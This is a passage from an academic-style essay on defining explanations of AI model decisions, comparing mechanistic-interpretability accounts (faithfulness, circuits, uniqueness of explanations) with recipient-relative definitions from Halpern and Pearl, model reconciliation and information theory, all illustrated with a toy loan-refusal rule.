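A program can compute the loan rule, H ∨ (L ∧ N), in more than one way. Program 1 computes L ∧ N (low income and no guarantor) and refuses the loan if that value or H (high debt) is 1. Program 2 computes H ∨ L and H ∨ N and refuses the loan if both are 1. The programs give the same output for all eight kinds of applicant, four of which appear below.

| Applicant (H, L, N) | Program 1: L ∧ N | Program 2: H ∨ L | Program 2: H ∨ N | Output of both |
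|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |

A researcher can tell the two programs apart only by looking inside them or changing something as they run. Suppose the researcher overwrites an intermediate value with 0 while the program is processing the applicant in the last row, whose only problem is high debt. In Program 1, L ∧ N was already 0, so the applicant is still refused, but in Program 2, changing H ∨ L to 0 gets the applicant approved.

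An explanation that describes Program 1 therefore predicts every output of Program 2 but is wrong about how Program 2 works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" for matching the outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" for matching the steps as well. Let E be an explanation written as an algorithm, and let M be a multi-layer network. For each layer i, E predicts values sᵢ, and M produces activations xᵢ, the numbers that its units pass on. E is explanatorily faithful to M, over some distribution of data, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at each layer.

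Trained networks do differ in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence had contained an odd number of 1s so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of selected units from one run into another, looking for the smallest set of units that transferred the answer in over 90% of cases. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs were identical at a particular delay. Observing those inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two networks over any number of trials, but recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

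### How a network could contain an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument begins with generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs that weren't in its training data. A network can do this only by exploiting regularities. They say a system has structure if someone can describe the process behind its behaviour in fewer bits than it takes to list the observations. Unlike random noise, a pendulum has structure in this sense, because an equation and a starting point can replace a long list of its positions.

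Training data inherit regularities from the natural world. A network that generalises must have captured some of these regularities, and it forms internal structure as it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this structure as an implicit explanation. They call the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structure it has learned, its "ur-explanation", from the German prefix for something original. An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. For Program 1, it would be that the program represents the combination of low income and no guarantor, and then combines this with debt. A researcher's own explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have merely memorised answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and that the ur-explanations of such networks may not be very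 interesting.

Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for an activation to represent a feature. It must affect the output, it must carry information about the feature, and a researcher must be able to cause a predictable mistake by planting that information in the wrong place. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes neurons that seem to affect the output without carrying the relevant information. In a small language model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons the values they had for other capitals also made almost no difference. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz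 found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the software around it. A language model, for example, only produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and the surrounding software uses them to select the text and may also use other tools or models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the field's focus on networks as a historical accident and expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for some complex systems.

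An ontic explanation consists of real entities. In one of their examples, someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes from start to finish without gaps. Someone who says that a heated metal rod grew longer because all metals expand with heat has cited a law. To describe the mechanism, they would have to say that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart. Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong. The claim that the bank uses Program 1 predicts that no change to L ∧ N will get an applicant with high debt approved.

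Abductive explanations and Shapley values fail the causal-mechanistic condition.

### Is an explanation a thing or a description?

The word "ontic" comes from a dispute in the philosophy of science over what kind of thing an explanation is. Wesley Salmon, whose 1984 book Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, held that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver also used "explanation" for the causes themselves. In that sense, the flow of ions through a nerve cell's membrane explains the cell's electrical pulse even if nobody has described it.

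Cory Wright objected, in *Mechanistic Explanation without the Ontic Conception* (2012), that explaining is something people do with representations such as texts and diagrams. A mechanism can produce a phenomenon, but it doesn't explain anything by itself. Alisa Bokulich, in *Representing and Explaining* (2018), also held that explanation requires representation, and she defended explanations that contain fictions. Physicists, for example, explain some features of atomic spectra with classical electron orbits, although they know electrons don't follow such orbits. Phyllis Illari tried to reconcile the two sides in a 2013 paper, arguing that a good mechanistic explanation has to describe the causal structure of the world in a form people can understand and use.

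A network can contain its own explanation only in Craver's sense. Wright could accept everything Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim about internal structure and still deny that the structure is an explanation. Their own account includes both ideas, because they regard a network's internal mechanisms as implicit explanations but also describe explanations as compressions that help people understand. They point out that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. If an explanation has to help someone understand, a mechanism that nobody has described is not yet an explanation.

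### The argument that there is only one

If each network had exactly one ur-explanation, researchers who disagreed about a network could in principle find out who was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a single ur-explanation by adapting the No Miracles Argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in scientific theories. In Hilary Putnam's version, successful theories are probably close to the truth, because otherwise their success in predicting new facts would be a miracle.

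They first apply this to networks, whose success on new data would be a miracle if their representations and computations didn't correspond, at least roughly, to anything in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass the tests for being representations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't approximately match the ur-explanation.

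They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined, that successful mechanistic explanations probably come close to them, and that ur-explanations are unique. The uniqueness claim doesn't follow. The argument gives a reason to believe an explanation that predicts well, but if two incompatible explanations predict equally well, it supports both. Their second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), opens with a real case in which two teams gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

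The complete record of a network's calculation for a given input is an account that matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want a shorter one that uses the concepts the network has learned, but there may be more than one way to shorten the record.

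### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched this network in two ways. The first was to look for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right outputs without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits, then looked for ways to assign each unit in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

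The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. A place counted as a perfect match if replacing its activations with those from another input always changed the network's output as the same swap would change the algorithm's. They tried only two algorithms but found matches for both, in 159 arrangements.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four made little further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten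 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

How much this matters depends on how the explanations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. The first two agree about every unit except the last, which reads two earlier units, U and V. The last unit computes "not U" in the first interpretation and "V and not U" in the second. These give different results only when U and V are both off, which no input can cause, because according to both interpretations V is on whenever U is off. But a researcher could force both units off, and the output would then be 1 if the first interpretation was right and 0 if the second was. Along these lines, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's internal states. The 159 arrangements are harder to dismiss, because they had already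 passed a test that involved changing the network's activations.

Other rival explanations may be compatible. The loan applicant with all three problems had two abductive explanations, and both are part of the truth about why he was refused. A network may likewise have two circuits that can each do the same job. Yavuz found signs of this in three language models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step's question into the two-step question often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7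 of 8 for the third. This happened mostly when the model had been less confident of its answer. The study is small, and it identified the separate subsets from the models' scores without checking the text the models would generate.

An explanation that mentioned both subsets would remove that conflict. But redundancy doesn't account for a single circuit with hundreds of interpretations, because those interpretations assign different operations to the same units.

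### Does a stricter test leave only one?

Stricter tests help only if researchers also limit what counts as a match. A network's activations aren't labeled, so comparing them with an algorithm requires a map from activations to the algorithm's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm.

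Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a language model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible enough maps, they obtained perfect matches between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most researchers avoid this problem by using only linear maps, but that assumes networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they store some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may be evidence of what a network has learned.

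Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an explanation, without having to say what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This could reduce the number of rival explanations if many of them turned out to be equivalent.

To test their method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers, and two count them to detect duplicates. They generated 100 networks from each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy, and scored the similarity of the networks' internal activations from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detected differences that the networks'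 accuracy didn't show. But Sun and Toneva also found that defining equivalence without reference to a level of abstraction leads to pathological results, so whether two interpretations count as the same depends on the level a researcher chooses.

Once researchers have made enough of these choices, a question about a mechanism can have one answer. He and colleagues studied the sentence-completion task in five language models that differed only in their random starting point. Each model had 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. In every model, exactly one pair of heads carried the answer in over 90% of cases. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some models needed three heads.

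They also audited seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims about circuits in advance and confirmed 220, with a fixed limit on the probability of error. The claims were limited, such as that a given number of heads is enough, but the results show that researchers can settle particular facts about a mechanism even when the complete explanation is uncertain.

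### What depends on the interpreter

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed criteria for choosing between rival explanations, including simplicity and success in predicting new data. They regard these as signs of truth. Another criterion is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make it worse. They measure this with

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

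where k is the complexity of the explanation E, and call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function. But a function can have several local maxima, so two very different explanations can both pass. Simplicity doesn't guarantee a single winner either, and it failed to produce one in Méloux and colleagues' networks. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures of simplicity is an explanation's length given a background theory. Readers with different background theories might therefore disagree about which explanation is shortest.

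In their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with, what she finds easy to understand, and what she wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee a model's safety, for example, needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote a remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision.

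Even a method that seems to rely only on the data can depend on assumptions. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into simpler features. Its users assume that only a few features are active at once and that the network represents them linearly.

They could reply that only the *best* explanation varies from person to person, while the ur-explanation stays the same, like Lewis's whole explanation of an event. But it is hard to say what the ur-explanation would be. If it includes everything that happens in the network, it is the complete record of the calculation, which is unique, but they don't consider that a good explanation. If it is shorter, somebody has to choose the level of detail and the measure of fit, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several candidates may remain even then.

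The concession leaves an important part of the system-only position intact. A network's activations, and the effects of changing them, don't depend on anyone's beliefs or purposes. If the bank uses Program 2, an explanation that describes Program 1 is wrong for the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor alike, even if all three find it convincing. Checking explanations against the system therefore protects against the danger Herman described, that explainers will adapt their accounts to users' mistakes. It also rules out explanations that comparing inputs and outputs could not. But the system alone may not determine which of the remaining explanations is *the* explanation.

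### Could people understand it?

An explanation that matches a network perfectly may still be beyond anyone's understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that affect a network's behaviour but that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. If a network relied heavily on such concepts, mechanistic interpretability might be impossible for it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form holds only that humans can understand most important behaviour. People might need a great deal of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The explanations would also have to be fairly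 short, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that their length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network.

They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave defining an explanatory complexity class to future work. But they think a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers reconsider whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability. Showing that ur-explanations exist wouldn't establish the conjecture, because a network could have a great deal of internal structure that no human could grasp. That structure would explain the network's behaviour in Craver's sense but not in Wright's.

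## What changes when the definition includes the recipient?

A definition that includes the recipient needs a way to describe her. Most formal versions use an epistemic state, the set of situations she considers possible. She knows a fact if it holds in every situation in the set, and she learns something when she can rule out some of those situations. A recipient who knows the loan rule but nothing about the applicant considers all eight kinds of applicant possible. If she learns that the applicant's income is low, four remain.

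### Explanations that reduce surprise

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors included the recipient in his definition of explanation in his 1988 book *Knowledge in Flux*. In one of his examples, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows how dangerous asbestos is, but not what Johansson did for a living, needs to hear about his job. A close friend who knows about the job needs to hear what asbestos does, and someone who knows neither needs both facts.

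Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper first published in 1997, set out Gärdenfors's definition formally. The recipient already knows the explanandum E, so for her its probability is 1 and nothing she learns can raise it. Gärdenfors therefore imagined her giving up her belief in E while keeping as many of her other beliefs as possible. A fact X explains E if she doesn't already know X and if, in this reduced state,

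P(E | X) > P(E).

Suppose a recipient knows the loan rule and considers the eight kinds of applicant equally likely. If he had not heard of the refusal, he would give it a probability of 5/8. Learning that the applicant has no guarantor raises this to 3/4, so that fact alone explains the refusal. Learning that her income is also low raises it to 1. Chajewska and Halpern measured explanatory power by dividing the new probability by the old one, which gives 1.2 for the missing guarantor alone and 1.6 for both facts.

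Chajewska and Halpern also found serious faults in the definition. Under it, "The model refused her and a coin landed heads" explains the refusal with the greatest possible power, because it contains the refusal itself. The definition also lets effects explain their causes. If Bob asks a doctor why David has a disease, the answer that David has one of its symptoms satisfies the definition, since the symptom makes the disease more likely. By the same reasoning, the bank's rejection letter would explain the refusal. They pointed out that the symptom would be a good answer to the question of why the doctor *believes* that David has the disease.

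### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In *Causes and Explanations* (2008, first published in 2005), Halpern and Pearl kept the epistemic state but replaced the rise in probability with causation. Facts cause an outcome if they and the outcome both occurred, changing them would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set of these facts meets these conditions. The version Halpern now uses also allows other facts to be held at their actual values when testing the change, which handles cases where a backup cause would have produced the outcome anyway. For example, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, the bottle would have broken even without her throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the intact bottle, and with that fact held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause.

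Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, gives the later version of the definition of explanation. Let K be the recipient's epistemic state. Each member of K is a setting, which combines a causal model (here, the loan rule) with the values of the facts. A set of facts X explains an outcome relative to K if it meets these conditions:

- **EX1(a), causation.** In every setting in K where X and the outcome both hold, at least one fact in X is a cause of the outcome, alone or together with other facts.
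- **EX1(b), sufficiency.** In every setting in K, making X true would produce the outcome.
- **EX2, minimality.** No smaller part of X meets both of these conditions.
- **EX3, possibility.** In at least one setting in K, X and the outcome both hold.

The explanation is nontrivial if it also meets a further condition:

- **EX4, novelty.** In at least one setting in K, the outcome holds and X doesn't.

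Suppose the recipient knows the rule but nothing about the applicant, and let X be "low income and no guarantor". As in the system-only answer, X is sufficient because the two facts together guarantee a refusal, and minimal because neither does so alone. X is also possible, and it is new to the recipient because, for all he knows, the model refused the applicant for high debt.

To check causation, he has to consider applicants with both problems, first with low debt and then with high debt. If debt is low, either fact is a cause by itself. If debt is high, changing income alone would make no difference, but changing debt and income together would get the applicant approved. Income is then part of a cause, which is enough to satisfy EX1(a). The set {L, N} therefore passes all five tests.

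A recipient who already knows that the applicant's income is low needs a shorter explanation. In every setting he considers possible, making "no guarantor" true is enough to produce a refusal, so adding her income to the explanation would violate minimality. The next table gives the results for five recipients, all of whom know the rule.

| What else the recipient knows | True explanation | Nontrivial? | False explanation that also passes |
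|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {L, N} | yes | {H} |
| income is low | {N} | yes | {H} |
| there is no guarantor | {L} | yes | {H} |
| debt is low | {L, N} | no | none |
| all three facts | {L} and {N}, separately | no | none |

The last column exists because the definition refers only to what the recipient considers possible. High debt would cause a refusal, and the first three recipients can't rule it out, so it counts as an explanation for them even though her debt is low. Halpern and Pearl acknowledged that people usually expect an explanation to be true. They left this requirement out of the basic definition but noted that it is easy to add by requiring X to hold in the actual situation.

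The omission also affects how the definition ranks explanations. Halpern suggests preferring the explanation that is more probable given the outcome. The model refuses five kinds of applicant. Four have high debt, and two have both a low income and no guarantor. If all five kinds are equally likely, the false explanation has a probability of 4/5 and the true one 2/5. A system that gave the recipient the explanation most probable to him would therefore tell him something false.

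The recipient who knows that her debt is low can work out the rest as soon as he hears of the refusal, so {L, N} is trivial for him. The remark "her debt was not high" allowed him to work this out, but it isn't an explanation for anyone in the table, because low debt doesn't cause refusals. The definition separates facts that cause the outcome from facts that help someone identify the cause, and a recipient may want either.

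The two versions of the definition differ for someone who knows everything. The original version requires an explanation to be new to him, so he has no explanation of the refusal. Under the later version, he has two trivial explanations. Halpern and Pearl defended the original result by saying that when a person discovers a fact and exclaims that it explains everything, the fact explains the outcome relative to what she knew before the discovery.

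A fact that doesn't fully explain something can still be a partial explanation. "Victoria took a vacation in the Canary Islands" explains her tan unless it was cloudy there and she tanned at a salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl give this partial explanation a goodness of 0.9. Halpern's later version measures causation and sufficiency separately. For the recipient who knows only the rule, the missing guarantor alone is sufficient for a refusal in 3/4 of the settings, and it is part of a cause in 2/3 of the settings where it occurs with a refusal.

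### A recipient who doesn't know the rule

The loan officer, by contrast, can see the facts on the applicant's form but doesn't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl also gave a general definition for recipients like him, who are uncertain about the causal model. An explanation then consists of a statement ψ about how causes work and a set of facts X, where X must be a cause in the models where ψ is true but need not be one in the others.

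Their example is paresis, a disease that only people with long-untreated syphilis develop, and few of them do. Someone who knows this and hears that a patient has paresis can infer that the patient had untreated syphilis. Someone who doesn't know it needs to be told both that untreated syphilis causes paresis and that the patient had syphilis that went untreated.

The loan officer is like Johansson's friend, who knows about the asbestos work but not its effects. Halpern and Pearl said that an explanation for such a person may include the causal model. But their general definition requires the facts in X to be new to the recipient. Read literally, that definition allows no explanation for the officer, because he already knows all the facts.

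One way around this is to treat the rule as another fact. Suppose the recipient thinks the bank might use one of three rules, which are to refuse people only for high debt, to refuse them for high debt or a low income, or the rule it really uses. If the causal model includes a variable for which rule applies, "the bank uses this rule" can meet all five conditions. The bank's model would have approved the applicant under the debt-only rule, so the choice of rule is a cause of her refusal. Halpern and Pearl remarked that adding variables easily creates explanations where there were none. They noted that people have introduced gods to explain events they could not otherwise explain, and that doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the name can serve as an explanation.

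*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the definition to any model that can evaluate statements of the form "if A were true, B would be true". Under the extended definition, A causes B if both are true and there is some other truth C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. A must still contain nothing unnecessary. The recipient's epistemic state is represented by a set of states in such a model, and each condition on explanations has a counterpart.

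Halpern and Pass proved that their definition agrees with the older one in causal models if C can only be a list of simple facts. The loan results therefore stay the same. But their definition also allows explanations that contain "either … or" or describe what someone believes, such as that an employee overrode the model because he believed the applicant had a guarantor.

This flexibility requires choosing which statements can serve as C, and the result depends on that choice. In their example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. The older definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, since entering the right code would have prevented it. If C can't contain "either … or", the new definition counts his running away as a cause only if he would have entered the right code had he stayed. If C can contain any "either … or"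 statement, everything becomes a cause of everything. Neither the system nor the recipient's knowledge determines which statements to allow.

### Explaining by correcting the recipient's picture

A recipient can also be certain of something false. Suppose the applicant is sure that the bank refuses people only for high debt, and knows that her debt is low. In every setting she considers possible, the model approves her, so no set of facts can meet EX3 and nothing counts as an explanation for her under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Repeating that her income is low and that she has no guarantor won't help, because she already knows both facts and sees no connection between them and the refusal.

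*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers robots that plan a series of actions. A robot chooses the best plan according to its own model of the task, but a person with a different model may expect another plan. The paper defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan look better.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Corrections that turn the human's model M_H into M′ explain the plan if

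C(π, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π, M_H) − C*(M_H).

The explanation is complete if the left side is zero, which means the person now judges the plan to be the best one. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted that without this requirement, a robot could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model.

In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm and thinks the step is unnecessary. The smallest complete explanation, which they call "minimally complete", is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked.

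That explanation can fail if the person later learns that the robot also has to crouch, but still doesn't know that tucking its arm makes it crouch. He will then expect a separate crouching step. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that no further correction can undo. Here it consists of two corrections: moving requires crouching, and tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two models. A plan patch explanation lists only the differences about actions in the plan, which is easy to compute but may leave the plan looking worse than an alternative.

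To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the human's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first, until the robot's plan is optimal. It gives priority to corrections that concern actions in either the robot's plan or the plan the human expected. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts instead from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that it can safely leave uncorrected.

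Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the human's model. In two types of problem with ten differences between the human's model and the system's, complete explanations needed one to three corrections and monotonic ones one to five. In a third type, with five differences, both kinds needed four or five. The search slows as differences accumulate. On four block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

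The loan model doesn't make plans, but the same idea applies if we replace the condition "the plan is optimal" with "the recipient can predict the refusal from what they believe about the model". The applicant who believes that only high debt leads to refusal needs one correction, that the bank also refuses people who have a low income and no guarantor. "The bank refuses everyone with a low income" would make the refusal equally predictable, but it is false of the bank's model.

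A different mistake shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose she believes that only high debt leads to refusal and that the bank counts her debt as high. Her picture predicts the refusal, but for the wrong reason. Because the prediction is correct, there is nothing to reconcile, so the smallest complete explanation is empty and leaves her mistake uncorrected.

The monotonic version is more helpful because it must still hold if she finds out that her debt is low. It therefore includes the missing rule. But it needn't correct her belief about her debt, since the refusal is predictable either way. From this version, she would conclude that she has all three problems and must reduce her debt as well as find a guarantor. She would need the full list of differences to learn that a guarantor is enough. Making an outcome predictable can therefore require less information than showing someone how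 to change it.

### What people give when they play the robot

The definition assumes that people explain by pointing out differences between two pictures of a situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue operation. Participants played a robot inside a damaged building. They saw an accurate map with a planned route and a teammate's map that showed some of the rubble in the wrong places. They had to annotate the teammate's map to show the teammate that the route was both possible and the best available.

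Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants received no further instructions, while another ten were told to use as little information as possible. The researchers excluded data from five people who had misunderstood the task, then sorted the remaining explanations into the types defined in 2017.

Participants clearly preferred to correct every difference between the maps when they weren't given the extra instruction. This may be because there were few differences and no time limit, as Chakraborti and colleagues suggested. Most explanations were minimally complete when participants did get the instruction, but it came close to describing a minimally complete explanation. This result therefore shows that people can produce such explanations when asked, but not that they prefer them.

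Participants mostly agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans but were less sure that corrections were sufficient. Many added written comments. This part of the study recorded what explainers chose to convey but did not measure whether it helped a recipient.

### Measuring how much an explanation tells someone

Model reconciliation counts corrections, and Halpern and Pearl's definition tests whether facts qualify. Another approach is to measure how much a recipient learns. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, choose the explanation e that carries the most information about the prediction ŷ, given the user's background u. In symbols, they maximise the conditional mutual information

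I(e; ŷ | u).

This is how much, on average, the explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose the inputs to the loan model are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A recipient who knows the rule but none of the inputs gives refusal a probability of 5/8, which corresponds to 0.95 bits of uncertainty. If he learns whether there is a guarantor, the probability becomes 3/4 or 1/2, and his uncertainty falls by about 0.05 bits on average, to 0.91 bits.

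Learning whether the applicant has a guarantor is worth more to a recipient who knows that the applicant's income is low. She starts with a 3/4 probability of refusal, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Refusal is certain without a guarantor and has a probability of 1/2 with one, so learning which is the case reduces her uncertainty to an average of 0.5 bits. The information is therefore worth 0.31 bits to her. It is worth nothing to a recipient who knows that the applicant's income is adequate, because a guarantor then makes no difference.

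Unlike the lists of facts, these numbers show how much one piece of knowledge increases the value of another. But an explanation that is informative on average may be a poor explanation of a particular refusal. The next table starts from the recipient who knows no inputs. Its last column gives the change in his surprise at a refusal when he learns the applicant's actual values. Surprise is measured as −log₂ of the probability he gives the refusal.

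| Inputs disclosed | Average information, in bits | Surprise at this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| debt | 0.55 | rises by 1.32 |
| income | 0.05 | falls by 0.26 |
| guarantor | 0.05 | falls by 0.26 |
| debt and income | 0.70 | rises by 0.32 |
| income and guarantor | 0.20 | falls by 0.68 |

If an explanation can disclose only one input, the measure selects debt. Her debt is low, so disclosing it lowers the probability of refusal from 5/8 to 1/4 and makes the outcome harder to understand. With two inputs, the measure selects debt and either of the others, although income and guarantor together guaranteed the refusal. The measure favours debt because debt settles more cases across all eight kinds of applicant. A designer who wanted to explain single decisions could use the last column instead, but that would be a different definition.

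A definition that includes the recipient must also specify when to measure the recipient's uncertainty. An applicant who has received her rejection letter is already certain of the prediction, so no explanation can reduce her uncertainty about it. Measuring her uncertainty before the letter arrived would solve the problem, as would Gärdenfors's device of imagining her without her belief about the prediction.

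### When the explainer is wrong about the recipient

All these definitions need a description of what the recipient knows, and in practice the explainer has to guess. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already had the human's model, written in the same format as its own. They acknowledged that the robot would normally have to learn this model.

In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020), a statement α explains β to someone if, after revising her beliefs to include α, she would believe β and her beliefs would still be consistent. The theory also includes the explainer's beliefs about the recipient, because he can only judge whether α would explain β to her from what he thinks she believes and how he thinks she would revise those beliefs.

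In their running example, Mary shares a house with Bob and Tom, and rain has come through a hole in the roof and made the floor wet. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom saw the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole. Mary therefore tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole.

Her explanations go wrong if she misjudges what her listeners know. If she forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, when he only needs to hear about the rain. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and Bob still can't see why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she doesn't explain anything.

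Overestimating what someone knows can do more harm than underestimating it. A bank clerk who wrongly assumes that a colleague knows the applicant's income will mention only the missing guarantor. The colleague can then give refusal a probability of 3/4 but can't explain it. If the clerk had instead underestimated what the colleague knew, he would have mentioned both facts and only repeated one the colleague already knew. An explainer who is unsure what someone knows therefore has a reason to say more.

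The same reasoning applies to groups. If one listener knows about the applicant's income, another knows about the guarantor and a third knows neither, a single explanation for all three has to include both facts. Similarly, Mary can tell Bob and Tom together about the rain and the hole. So for a mixed or unknown audience that knows the rule, the definition that includes the recipient gives the same explanation as the system-only definition, {L, N}. If audience members also hold different false beliefs about the rule, each belief may need its own correction, which can make the explanation much longer.

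Shvo and colleagues also considered explainers who want to inform some listeners but not others. "There was no guarantor" explains the refusal to a colleague who knows that the applicant's income is low, but not to a bystander who doesn't. A more complete explanation would have revealed her income to the bystander.

Belief revision lets their definition handle mistaken recipients. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, if an applicant is certain that her debt counts as high, K contains no setting where it is low. New information can rule out settings but can't restore one she has wrongly excluded. Revision lets her abandon the false belief when she hears that the bank classed her debt as low.

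But the definition is too permissive in other ways. It doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even the explainer to believe it. Mary could tell Bob that Tom had poured water all over the floor, even if she knew he hadn't. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a reason to prefer one explanation to another, along with brevity and plausibility. The definition also doesn't require α to contribute to the belief in β. An applicant who already knows that the model refused her will still believe it after hearing that today is Tuesday, so the day of the week counts as an explanation of the refusal.

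They suggest that an explainer who is unsure about a recipient could ask her questions, learn from explanations that fail, or look for an explanation that works for every belief she might hold. The recipient can also help by considering what the explainer probably thinks she knows.

### Recipients who don't reason perfectly

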